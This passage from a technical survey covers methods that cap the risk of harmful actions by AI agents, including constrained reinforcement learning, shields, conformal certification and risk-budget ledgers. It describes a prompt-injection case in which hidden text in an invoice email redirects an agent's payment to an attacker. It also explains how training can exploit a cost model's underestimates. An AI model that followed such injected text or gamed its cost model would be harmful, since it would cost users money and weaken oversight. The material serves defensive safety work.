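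| Task | What the agent limits | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Average cost | 25.9 | 23.7 | 35% | 43.7 |
| PointGoal1 | Overshoot | 25.4 | 12.0 | 8% | 31.7 |
| PointButton1 | Average cost | 17.8 | 27.7 | 44% | 45.8 |
| PointButton1 | Overshoot | 13.4 | 15.7 | 18% | 42.5 |
| Ant (velocity) | Average cost | 3,281 | 20.2 | 37% | 30.6 |
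| Ant (velocity) | Overshoot | 3,089 | 24.8 | 40% | 27.6 |

In PointGoal1, where a small robot drives to a goal, limiting the overshoot greatly reduced the share of episodes over budget and lowered the return by only 2%. In PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons, the limit also reduced that share, but it lowered the return by a quarter, and 18% of episodes still went over budget.

In the Ant task, UCP went over budget slightly more often than the other agent, though by smaller amounts. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that agents in the velocity tasks tend to run too fast early on, use up their budget and then slow down. An agent that aims to finish exactly at its limit will often end up slightly above it.

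Training for one fixed budget reduced the overshoots further but made the agent more cautious. With a budget of 25, fewer than 1% of PointGoal1 episodes went over, and the average return was 23.3. In PointButton1, about 5% of episodes went over, and the average return fell to 8.9.

A budget of zero is closest to a ban on harmful false actions, because any cost exceeds it. With this budget, the flexible version of UCP still exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 1.9 in PointGoal1 and 2.4 in PointButton1. Its average return, which measures how much useful work the agent does, also fell from 13.4 to 1.4 in PointButton1.

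UCP also earned far more reward than older methods in the navigation tasks, but the new constraint doesn't account for all of the gain. In PointGoal1, a standard Lagrangian agent had an average return of 16.0. A version of UCP that limited average cost and didn't track its budget reached 28.5, although its average cost of 26.2 was slightly over the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute part of the improvement to standard techniques, such as predicting the whole distribution of costs, and say they have no theoretical analysis of the method. The 8% is therefore a measured frequency in one simulated task, and an operator who wanted a guarantee would have to certify the trained policy separately.

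### Filtering actions during training

A shield checks each action an agent is about to take and can replace it with a safer one. Conventional shields block every action that a model of the environment marks as unsafe. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that needs no such model and allows some risk. It works both during and after training.

ProSh gives the agent a risk budget x, the expected cost it may still incur. For each action, a network called the backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost the agent could achieve if it took that action. At each step, the policy proposes probabilities for its actions and assigns each action a part of the risk budget. Each part must be at least the critic's estimate for that action.

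Let t be the average amount assigned, weighted by the proposed probabilities. If t is at most x, the shield leaves the proposal alone. If t is above x, the shield makes the agent take the safest available action with probability

m = (t − x)/(t − q)

and follow the original proposal otherwise. Here q is the critic's estimate for the safest action. For example, if the agent has 0.5 left, its proposal would use 1.0 and the safest action would use 0.2, then m is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The average is then 0.375 × 1.0 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, exactly the remaining budget. If even the safest action would use more than x, the agent takes it anyway, because it has nothing better.

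Hamel-de le Court and colleagues prove that a shielded policy satisfies

E[C] ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where C is the discounted cost, x₀ is the risk budget at the start and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The starting budget must be at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the expected cost can exceed the budget by 2. Suppose instead that a failed episode costs 1 and the operator wants at most a 1% chance of failure. To keep the extra term below another 1%, the critic's error could be no more than 0.00005 anywhere. Removing the discount, so that late failures count in full, isn't an option, because the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

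Measuring Δ directly requires knowing the true lowest cost for every state and action. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues cite results showing that the error shrinks to zero under certain conditions, for example in small tasks where the agent tries every action often enough. For an agent with access to a live database, trying every action would include deleting the database. The critic is also likely to be least accurate at the start of training, when the agent most needs the shield.

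The bound limits the expected cost, so ProSh can still mix safe and dangerous behaviour. In a longer version of the paper, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give an example in which the best policy under a limit of 0.5 takes a costly action half the time. They present this as an advantage over conventional shields, which would block the action completely. That makes sense if the cost is fuel or wear on a robot, but an operator worried about deleted databases may prefer the conventional shield. Their proof that shielding doesn't rule out the best policy covers only deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result.

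The ProSh experiments covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh's cost stayed below the limit throughout training in the two velocity tasks, and after a few steps in the two circle tasks. In the two goal tasks, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation around it extended above the limit. CPO's costs kept fluctuating even after long training, and the two Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit in most tasks. Only one other method was as safe as ProSh, and it usually earned less reward. Three runs per task are too few to say much about rare failures, but the results suggest that a shield can prevent many of the violations that occur during training with other methods.

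### Language models

Researchers at Peking University brought constrained training to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model on a single score that predicts which responses people prefer. The researchers instead asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained one model to predict helpfulness, as the reward, and another to predict harm, as the cost. They used the Lagrangian method to make a language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted cost below a limit.

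A limit on average cost lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. For example, a harmful response might have a cost of 1 and any other response a cost of 0. If 1% of prompts ask for dangerous help, a model that always gives that help but is otherwise harmless has an average cost of 0.01, so it meets a limit of 0.01.

The measured cost is also a prediction, so training tends to favour responses whose harm the cost model underestimates (the optimiser's curse). Raising λ doesn't correct this, because it only puts more weight on the same faulty predictions.

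The flaw that He and colleagues found in GRPO, which can cancel out the size of a penalty, can also weaken the effect of λ. If eight responses to a prompt are equally helpful and one of them is harmful, the harmful one gets the same score whether λ is 1 or 9. The size of λ matters only in groups where helpfulness also varies. A designer who combines GRPO with the Lagrangian method could therefore see λ climb for many rounds with little effect on behaviour. Scaling reward and cost separately before applying λ would avoid the cancellation.

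## Certifying a limit from held-out data

The guarantees for trained policies depend on quantities that designers can rarely measure, such as a network's largest error over all states. An operator can get firmer evidence by testing the finished policy on calibration data (labelled cases kept out of training) and letting the agent execute only the actions that the test supports. This works even for a policy that nobody understands, because the test uses only the proposed actions and whether each was right.

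### Scores and thresholds

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Give every proposed action a score, where a higher score means that the action is more likely to be wrong.
2. Execute the action if its score is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise refer it to a person.
3. Use the calibration data to choose a τ that keeps the risk within the limit α.

The score might come from the model's stated confidence, from disagreement between several attempts at the same task, or from a separate checking program. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability. If it separates right actions from wrong ones poorly, the agent has to refer more cases, but the limit can still hold.

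Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the procedure to whole runs of an agent that looks up documents and calls other programs. They score each step between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into one for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give a run score of about 0.35. Opoku and Banahene score the whole run because an answer can look fine even when the agent relied on the wrong document, which a score based only on the answer may miss.

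The third step of the procedure, choosing the threshold, is the hard one. The operator needs a safety margin because picking the most permissive threshold at which the observed share of false actions is at most α favours thresholds that happened to do well on the calibration data. This is the optimiser's curse again. The size of the margin depends on the kind of guarantee the operator wants.

### A limit that holds on average

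Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show that a very small margin is enough if the limit only has to hold on average. With n calibration cases, the operator picks the largest τ for which

(number of false actions executed at τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled invoices and α = 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong payments, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. With fewer than 99 invoices, no threshold meets the limit, because the added 1 puts the result above 1% even with no wrong payments.

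If the operator knew the outcome of the next case, they could choose the largest threshold at which at most a share α of all n + 1 cases are false actions. The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 and its chance of being a false action is at most α. Because the operator doesn't know the outcome, they assume the worst and add 1 to the count of false actions. This can only make the threshold stricter, and the chance remains at most α because a stricter threshold can't turn a referral into a false action.

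The guarantee is an average over both the next case and the calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and by chance it may give a threshold that is too lenient. In the invoice example, if no two scores are equal and the limit binds, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-action rate is above 1%, and about 7% give one whose rate is above 1.5%. The sets that give rates below 1% bring the average down to the limit.

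The original experiments show the same pattern. In one of them, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a program that marks polyps in pictures of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. (Some of that variation came from the test images, of which there were only 781.)

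The method limits the false-action rate when applied to false actions, not selective risk. An agent that acts in 2% of cases and is wrong half the time meets a 1% limit, although its selective risk is 50%. The method can't simply be applied to selective risk, because its proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. A stricter threshold can increase selective risk, as it did when the invoice agent stopped paying the easy bills. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the limit.

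They also restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, but this can be very cautious. Two other papers relax the condition instead. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that no single calibration case has much influence on the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees when there are enough calibration cases relative to the number of thresholds. For the ordinary problem, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid rule of this type.

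### A limit that holds with high probability

An operator who will calibrate once and then run the agent for a year may want more than an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a guarantee of the form

P(true risk at the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the certificate error, the chance that the calibration data were misleading enough to certify a threshold that breaks the limit. The operator fixes a list of N thresholds in advance and tests each one against the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. Each test produces a p-value, and a small p-value means that results this good would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ/N. Dividing by N, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of passing even one bad threshold below δ.

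The operator may then use any threshold that passed, including the one that lets the agent do the most work. The loss doesn't have to fall as the threshold becomes stricter, so the method can also certify selective risk. It requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases.

The easiest p-value to calculate, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), uses Hoeffding's inequality. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes it as

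p = exp(−2m × (α − observed risk)²)

for an observed risk below α, where m is the number of records. For selective risk, only executed records count. Setting p equal to δ/N and solving for the gap gives the margin that the operator needs between the observed risk and the limit:

margin = √( ln(N/δ) / (2m) )

Suppose the operator tests 20 thresholds with δ = 0.1, and the agent executed 28,000 calibration records at one of them. The margin for that threshold is

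√( ln(200) / 56,000 ) ≈ 0.0097

or about one percentage point. To pass at α = 0.01, the observed risk can therefore be at most about 0.0003, which is seven wrong actions in 28,000. A policy with a true risk of 0.005 would make about 140. This test can't certify it at 0.01, even though its true risk is only half the limit. The operator would need about 106,000 executed records for an observed risk of 0.005 to pass.

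This failure comes from the inequality, not a lack of data. Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as much as a coin flip, while an error that happens once in 200 actions varies far less. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is sharper because it accounts for this. With 140 wrong actions in 28,000, it is below 10⁻¹⁸, so the threshold passes. It would still pass with roughly 230 wrong actions. The plain Hoeffding version appears in many introductions, but an operator whose agent rarely errs should avoid it.

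The operator can also use fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ by the number of thresholds. The operator must order the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, starting with the one that seems safest, then test each in turn at the full δ and stop at the first failure. Using the full δ reduces the Hoeffding margin to about 0.0064, which is still too large to certify a risk limit of 0.01 when the observed risk is 0.005.

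The stronger guarantee costs little here if the operator uses the sharper p-value. Conformal risk control would allow 279 false actions in 28,000 decisions at a 1% limit, compared with roughly 230 wrong actions in 28,000 executed ones for Learn then Test. (The two counts limit different quantities, unless the agent acts in every case.)

A certificate with α = 1% and δ = 10% implies that the next action has an error probability of at most 11%, not 1%, because the certificate itself may be faulty. Wang, Xie and colleagues build this sum into their method in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. They split the operator's total budget for wrong actions into parts for calibration failure, the remaining risk of the action, and the loss from summarising a debate between language models in a few numbers. The system acts only if similar past debates give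 a high enough lower bound on its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' system used only 9–12% of its budget on the datasets where it acted, and it automated up to 84% of decisions. Its guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test because it depends on assumptions about how accuracy varies between similar debates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple thresholds, tuned afterwards for each task, can match the quality of the system's decisions.

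### Capping departures from a safe policy

A threshold can only block actions that the policy proposes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, change how often the agent takes each action instead. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be within the limit, and an optimised policy π₁, which promises more reward but hasn't been tested. Their combined policy takes action a in situation x with probability

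min( π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) ) / ψ

The number β caps the likelihood ratio π₁/π₀, which measures how much more often the optimised policy takes an action than the safe policy does. Dividing by ψ, the sum of the capped values, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the invoice agent can refer an invoice to an employee, pay it after a check, or pay it immediately.

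| Action | Wrong when taken | Safe policy | β = 1 | β = 2 | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0% | 90% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| Pay after a check | 1% | 9% | 45% | 60% | 50% |
| Pay at once | 10% | 1% | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| False-action rate | | 0.19% | 0.95% | 1.27% | 4.5% |

The operator chooses β using only records from the safe policy, without first trying the optimised policy on real invoices. Each record gets a weight equal to the combined policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the safe policy's probability of it. At β = 1, for example, a record of paying at once counts five times, because the combined policy pays at once in 5% of cases and the safe policy in 1%. The weighted average loss estimates the combined policy's risk.

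As in conformal risk control, the calculation includes the unknown next case and assumes it goes wrong. The operator starts with a small β, raises it in steps, and keeps the last value before the estimated risk first exceeds α. With 10,000 records that match the table exactly, the estimate at β = 1 is (95 + 5)/10,005, or just under 1%. A 1% limit therefore allows a β of about 1, and the agent pays half the invoices instead of a tenth.

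To act, the agent can use rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

min( 1, β × π₀(a | x) / π₁(a | x) )

If the agent rejects an action, it draws again. At β = 1, it keeps every referral, 18% of the checked payments and 2.5% of the immediate ones. It keeps one draw in five overall, so each decision takes five draws on average. The agent never has to calculate ψ, which would be impractical if the actions were long texts. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy is usually faster.

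Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, M − α) × ε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures instability. Roughly, ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 0.01, M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0199. An average change of only 1% in β is therefore enough to almost double the limit.

The proof also assumes exact weights. When the calibration records come from several earlier policies, computing exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the data, so Prinster and colleagues use an approximation that the proof doesn't cover. They assume too that the safe policy is within the limit, that the agent can calculate its own action probabilities, and that the mix of cases stays the same. The last assumption would fail if fraudsters changed their methods after calibration.

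The first of three main experiments used a related method for choosing thresholds, which also starts from the cautious end and stops at the first failure. The method removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. The limits on the average share of remaining claims that were false ranged from 0.5% to 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, that share stayed at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test and the repaired version of conformal risk control, and often many more.

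The second experiment tested the capped policy on a program that chose which data to learn from, using three datasets about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers marked some records as forbidden and set a 20% limit on choosing them. The program stayed within the limit while its prediction error fell, and on some datasets it ended up more accurate than a program without a limit.

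In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design, where some sequences are impossible to make. Without a cap, the share of impossible sequences quickly rose above 80%. The cap limited this share, and when it was set above 60%, the model sometimes found slightly better sequences than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

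A forbidden record or an impossible sequence wastes an attempt, and the two experiments with capped policies used limits of 20% or more. The results show that the calibration can work in practice, but they are weak evidence that it would work for a 1% limit on wrong payments. At a limit that low, the safe policy's records would contain few errors, and β could depend heavily on each one.

### Quantilisers

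Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler way to stay close to a trusted policy in 2016. A quantiliser ranks possible actions by estimated utility and takes the top fraction q, measured by how often a reference policy would choose them. It then picks at random within that fraction, in proportion to the reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so for any cost that can't be negative,

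expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference policy

In the invoice example, suppose the agent ranks paying at once first, paying after a check second and referring last. With q = 0.2, the top fifth contains all immediate payments (1%), all checked payments (9%) and enough referrals to make up the other 10%. Dividing these shares by 0.2 gives 5%, 45% and 50%, the same policy as with β = 1. The bound is 5 × 0.19%, or 0.95%, which this policy reaches.

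The quantiliser's bound holds without anyone labelling harmful actions or even specifying the harm. If the reference policy rarely causes some harm that nobody thought of, the quantiliser causes it at most 1/q times as often. Conformal Policy Control needs harm labels, but it can use them to allow larger departures from the reference policy. If all of the reference policy's mistakes came from actions that the optimised policy avoids, the data could support a very large β, while the quantiliser's guarantee would still be 1/q times the reference policy's expected harm.

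A quantiliser can't do much better than its reference policy if that policy almost never takes the best actions. The bound is also useful only if the reference policy's own expected cost is small. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* argues that this assumption may be reasonable for some tasks but is unrealistic for a fully general autonomous agent, because even demonstrated actions could have enormous effects later. If each of the reference policy's actions has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe that costs a trillion dollars, its expected cost from that risk alone is $1,000 per action, and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could have an expected cost 100 times as high, or $100,000.

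### A limit that holds at every moment

All of these methods calibrate a policy and then keep it fixed. Some operators keep training the model while it is in use, so old calibration data no longer describe it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions and is updated every week. Under its contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and guideline citations. The hospital wants to know at every moment that its own answers are within this limit, rather than that similar hospitals meet it on average.

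Conformal Selective Acting runs a separate test for each of 15 thresholds. Each test works like a gambler's account that starts at 1 and bets that its threshold is safe. Suppose the limit is 5% and the test always bets half of its account. If the threshold would release an answer and the answer passes the check, the account is multiplied by

1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025

If the answer fails, the account is multiplied by

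1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525

If the threshold would withhold the answer, its account doesn't change. The average multiplier is 1 when exactly 5% of answers fail and below 1 when more fail, so an unsafe threshold's account doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such an account ever reaches 150 is at most 1/150, however long the test runs. If the system certifies a threshold when its account reaches 150, the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold among the 15 is at most 10%.

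At this bet, certification takes 203 passes if there are no failures, and each failure raises that number by about 26. Khosravi and Huo's actual method adjusts the bet to the results so far and requires somewhat stronger evidence, to allow for restarting the tests when the model changes. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases nothing until one is certified.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the selective risk stays within a bound at every round simultaneously. The bound is α plus an allowance for changes in the model, plus a slack that shrinks as the number of released answers N grows. The main part of the slack is a constant times

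√( ( ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e) ) / N )

The theorem doesn't give the constant's value. If the constant were 1 and δ were 0.1, this part would be about 20 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2 points after 10,000. The proof therefore gives the hospital little protection against an early run of failures, although Khosravi and Huo cite such failures as a reason to use the method.

The guarantee also covers only what the automatic check, or verifier, can detect. An answer that quotes the right dose for the wrong illness may pass. All the experiments use verifiers that give a definite verdict, and Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect verifiers, such as another language model, to future work. The method is most useful when the verdict comes only after the decision to release an answer, because an operator who had the verdict earlier could withhold every answer that failed.

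The first set of experiments used eight collections of questions, six limits and ten repetitions, for 480 streams of answers. Khosravi and Huo counted a violation whenever the share of failures exceeded the limit itself, without the slack, and found none. The table shows four of the eight collections, each at the lowest limit where any of the older calibration methods released answers.

| Questions | Failures with no filter | Limit | Answers released | Failures among released |
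|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 25.7% | 20% | 49.9% | 8.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

Conformal risk control also had no violations in the 480 streams, but it released no answers in 26 of the 48 combinations of questions and limit. In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept training the models between rounds. Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in these 100 streams and released at least half of the answers in each of the five settings, whose limits ranged from 15% to 40%.

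The third set arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders. There were again no violations in 160 streams, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as the only method that satisfies the limit without refusing in every setting. Refusing was probably the right response to such data, but an operator should expect the system to stop working at times. Since the limits were all 5% or more, the experiments don't show how long certification would take at 0.1%.

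### Rare fields in a tool call

An agent usually acts by making a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. The request has several fields, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an email containing an invoice and hidden text that tells it to pay a different account. The money goes to the attacker even though most of the fields may be correct.

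If the operator limits the average error over all fields, harmless fields can offset errors in the dangerous ones, just as safe referrals offset risky payments. Let p be the share of fields that have a particular role, such as naming a recipient. Even if every error occurs in that role, the average is only p times the role's error rate. A limit of α on the average therefore guarantees only that

error rate for the role ≤ α/p

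In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 12% of fields named a target, such as a payment account or an email recipient. A 1% limit on the average error rate across all fields so allows an error rate of about 8% for targets. In one of their tests, with a 10% limit on the average, 2.9% of all fields had errors that got through, but these included every target field that was attacked.

An operator could tighten the overall limit to α × p, but that would also restrict harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues instead apply conformal risk control separately to each role, so recipients, passwords and message texts each have their own threshold and limit. The score for each field measures how much more its content resembles untrusted text, such as a web page, than the user's instructions.

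In replays of recorded runs of six language models under attack, separate thresholds with a 1% limit gave average error rates for targets between 0% and 0.3%. The methods with a single threshold either exceeded the limit for some models or blocked much more useful work for others. A weaker score that didn't use information about the attacker's text also kept target errors at or below 0.3% under a 2% limit.

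The protection reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 39.7% of attacked runs, and the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. With separate limits, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the system rejected suspicious calls. Replacing suspicious fields with trusted values raised this to 25.2%. A simpler defence with a fixed threshold let 2.1% of attacks succeed and completed 27.2% or 32.3% of tasks, depending on how it responded to suspicious calls. An operator might reasonably prefer the simpler defence for an agent that sends emails, but perhaps not for one that sends payments.

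Separate limits also need enough labelled cases for each role, because conformal risk control can't certify a limit below 1/(n + 1) from n cases. Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords, and sometimes none. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to combine credentials with targets and commands. The certificate then applies to the combined group, which can again meet the limit even when the error rate for credentials exceeds it.

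The measured error rate also depends on how common attacks are:

error rate = share of fields attacked × share of attacked fields that get through

In these tests, attackers attacked 85–94% of the target fields. If a real agent faced attacks on only 1% of its target fields, it could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that limits the share of attacks that get through, which seems better for payments. Neither version covers a wrong choice of tool, a missing action or actions in the wrong order.

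The table compares the methods' guarantees.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Type of guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | False-action rate, or another average loss | On average over calibration sets and the next case | Exchangeable cases; a stricter threshold never increases the loss |
| Learn then Test | Selective risk, or another average loss | With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data | Independent cases from the same distribution as future ones |
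| Conformal Policy Control | Expected loss of the capped policy | On average, with an added term for instability | Safe policy within the limit; known action probabilities; exact weights; unchanged mix of cases |
| Quantiliser | Expected cost of the chosen action | At most 1/q times the reference policy's expected cost | Non-negative cost; a reference policy with a low expected cost |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Selective risk in one deployment, as judged by the verifier | At every round at once, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, plus slack | Reliable verifier; higher scores mean higher risk; limited change between restarts |
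| Role-stratified control | Share of each role's fields that an attacker changed and the system let through | On average for each role, or for all roles at once with probability at least 1 − δ | Exchangeable fields within each role (independent for the second guarantee); enough labelled fields |

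## Sharing one risk budget over a whole task

Most of these certificates cover a single action or an average over many actions, but a small risk per action grows into a large one over a long task. To keep the probability of failure in an episode below α, an operator can divide α among the actions and track how much of it the agent has used in a ledger.

### Dividing the limit in advance

Suppose a task has K steps and the operator gives step k an allowance α_k. Let p_k be the probability of a harmful false action at that step. If every p_k is at most its allowance, and the allowances sum to at most α, then by Boole's inequality (also called the union bound)

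P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + … + p_K ≤ α₁ + … + α_K ≤ α

As before, the errors don't have to be independent.

The simplest method gives each step an equal share of the risk budget. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers systems that classify network traffic, identify the type of attack and then respond to it. With a 10% limit, each of these three steps gets about 3.3%. On long tasks the shares become tiny. A 1% limit over 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% for each. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that such small limits are close to outright bans.

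If errors are independent, the steps do have to be about that safe, but the bound is stricter than necessary when failures tend to happen together. If all 1,000 steps failed in exactly the same episodes, the true risk would be 0.001%, a thousandth of the limit. Li gives a less extreme example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With a correlation of about 0.3, the average in Li's experiments, the chance of at least one failure is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% for independent errors and a bound of 10%.

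Li tightens the bound by subtracting overlaps, where the overlap of two steps is the probability that both fail. The method subtracts only K − 1 overlaps, chosen so that they link all K steps without forming a loop, which keeps the bound from falling below the true risk. Subtracting the overlap of every pair gives the exact risk for two steps, but can give a figure below the true risk for three or more. Suppose three steps always fail together, with probability p. Their separate risks sum to 3p and the three overlaps also sum to 3p, so subtracting every overlap gives zero. Li's method subtracts only two overlaps and gives the correct risk, 3p − 2p = p.

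Accounting for the overlap between steps may not tighten the bound enough to justify the work. In Li's tests on a two-step system, combining separate certificates for the steps with their overlap tightened the bound by only 0.6% on average. Auditing whole runs and counting how many contained any failure tightened it by 13.7%.

That is a reason to certify whole runs where possible. Opoku and Banahene's guarantee allows any dependence between the steps of a run, as long as the runs are exchangeable, but it holds only on average over calibration sets. *PASC* (2026) calibrates all the stages of a fixed language-processing system together. It attributes the waste from setting separate limits to overlap between stages, since several are often easy on the same examples. Both methods need labelled runs that resemble the agent's future tasks.

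### Unequal shares

Equal shares also give some of the risk budget to steps that don't need it. Suppose a maintenance task has ten steps. Eight only read files and can do no harm. The other two change a database, each with a 0.4% risk of harm. If a 1% limit is split into equal shares of 0.1%, the agent can make neither change. If the operator instead gives 0.4% to each change and nothing to the reading steps, the agent can do the whole task at a total risk of at most 0.8%.

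The union bound depends only on the total risk allowance, so the operator can divide that total in whichever way allows the most useful work. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) divides a risk allowance this way for a small passenger aircraft that has to avoid a storm and a no-fly zone. The passengers limit the chance of entering either to 0.0001%. Allowance is of little use in open sky, but near the storm it can permit a shorter route.

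In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) divide the risk budget by repeated adjustment and illustrate the method with a docking spacecraft. Their algorithm starts from some division, finds the best controls for it, and calculates the true risk at each constraint. Where the true risk is below the allowance, it moves some of the allowance to constraints that have used theirs up. It repeats this until the control objective stops improving. The calculation relies on a known linear model with normally distributed noise, and nobody has a comparable model of a language-model agent with access to a database.

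### Spending the limit as the task proceeds

An agent often can't list its actions in advance. The operator can instead set each allowance just before the action and deduct it from what remains:

remaining budget = α − sum of the allowances used so far

Statisticians use the same method to test a long series of hypotheses. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls the remaining budget "wealth" and describes "alpha-death", in which the allowance for each test becomes so small that the tests stop finding anything. An agent that has used up its risk budget has a similar problem, because it must either stop or refer everything to a person.

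Restoring an allowance when the action turns out well would destroy the guarantee. With a 1% limit, an agent could take an action with a 1% risk, get its allowance back and take another. After 100 such actions with independent errors, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

Wang and Gros avoid the waste of the union bound by tracking the probability that the rest of a mission will be safe. If the original plan is 99% safe, this probability can rise or fall during a mission, but its average over the missions that are still safe never drops below 99%. The controller may switch to a new plan at any step if the new plan's probability of staying safe from the current position is at least an agreed fraction of the old plan's. The probability that the whole mission is safe is then at least the original plan's probability multiplied by all the agreed fractions. A plan that starts at 99.5%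 can therefore lose a further 0.5% through replanning and still meet a 99% requirement.

This method requires a model that can predict the rest of the mission. It also limits only the average risk across missions, which passengers on an unlucky flight might reasonably object to. If a gust leaves an aircraft with only an 80% chance of finishing safely, the rule lets it continue because luckier flights make up for it.

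### Progressive Risk Vesting

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies a ledger to agents that create other agents. For example, a coding agent repairing a live service might create helpers to diagnose the fault and draft a patch, and these might create helpers of their own. Most of the helpers work in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose controls prevent the harm in question.

Under Progressive Risk Vesting (PRV), sandboxed work uses computing power but none of the risk budget. When a helper asks to do something irreversible, such as deploying code, a separate program called the governor sets an allowance for the request. If enough budget remains, the governor deducts the allowance before permitting the action. A rejected request uses none of the budget, but a retry needs a new allowance. An agent may pass part of its budget to its helpers but can't copy it, so ten helpers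 can't each use the same 1%.

Let H_i be the event that approved action i causes harm, and a_i its allowance. The guarantee has two conditions. The allowances must sum to at most α in every run, and each one must satisfy

P(H_i | everything known before approval) ≤ a_i

"Everything known" includes the results of earlier actions and whatever information the agent used to select this request. For the first n approved actions, the proof is

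P(any of H₁, …, H_n) ≤ P(H₁) + … + P(H_n)

= E[P(H₁ | history)] + … + E[P(H_n | history)]

≤ E[a₁ + … + a_n] ≤ α

The first line is the union bound. The second holds because an overall probability is the average of the conditional ones, and the third follows from the two conditions. If a run has fewer than n actions, the missing ones count as harmless and have an allowance of zero. The argument works for every n, so it also covers tasks with no fixed length.

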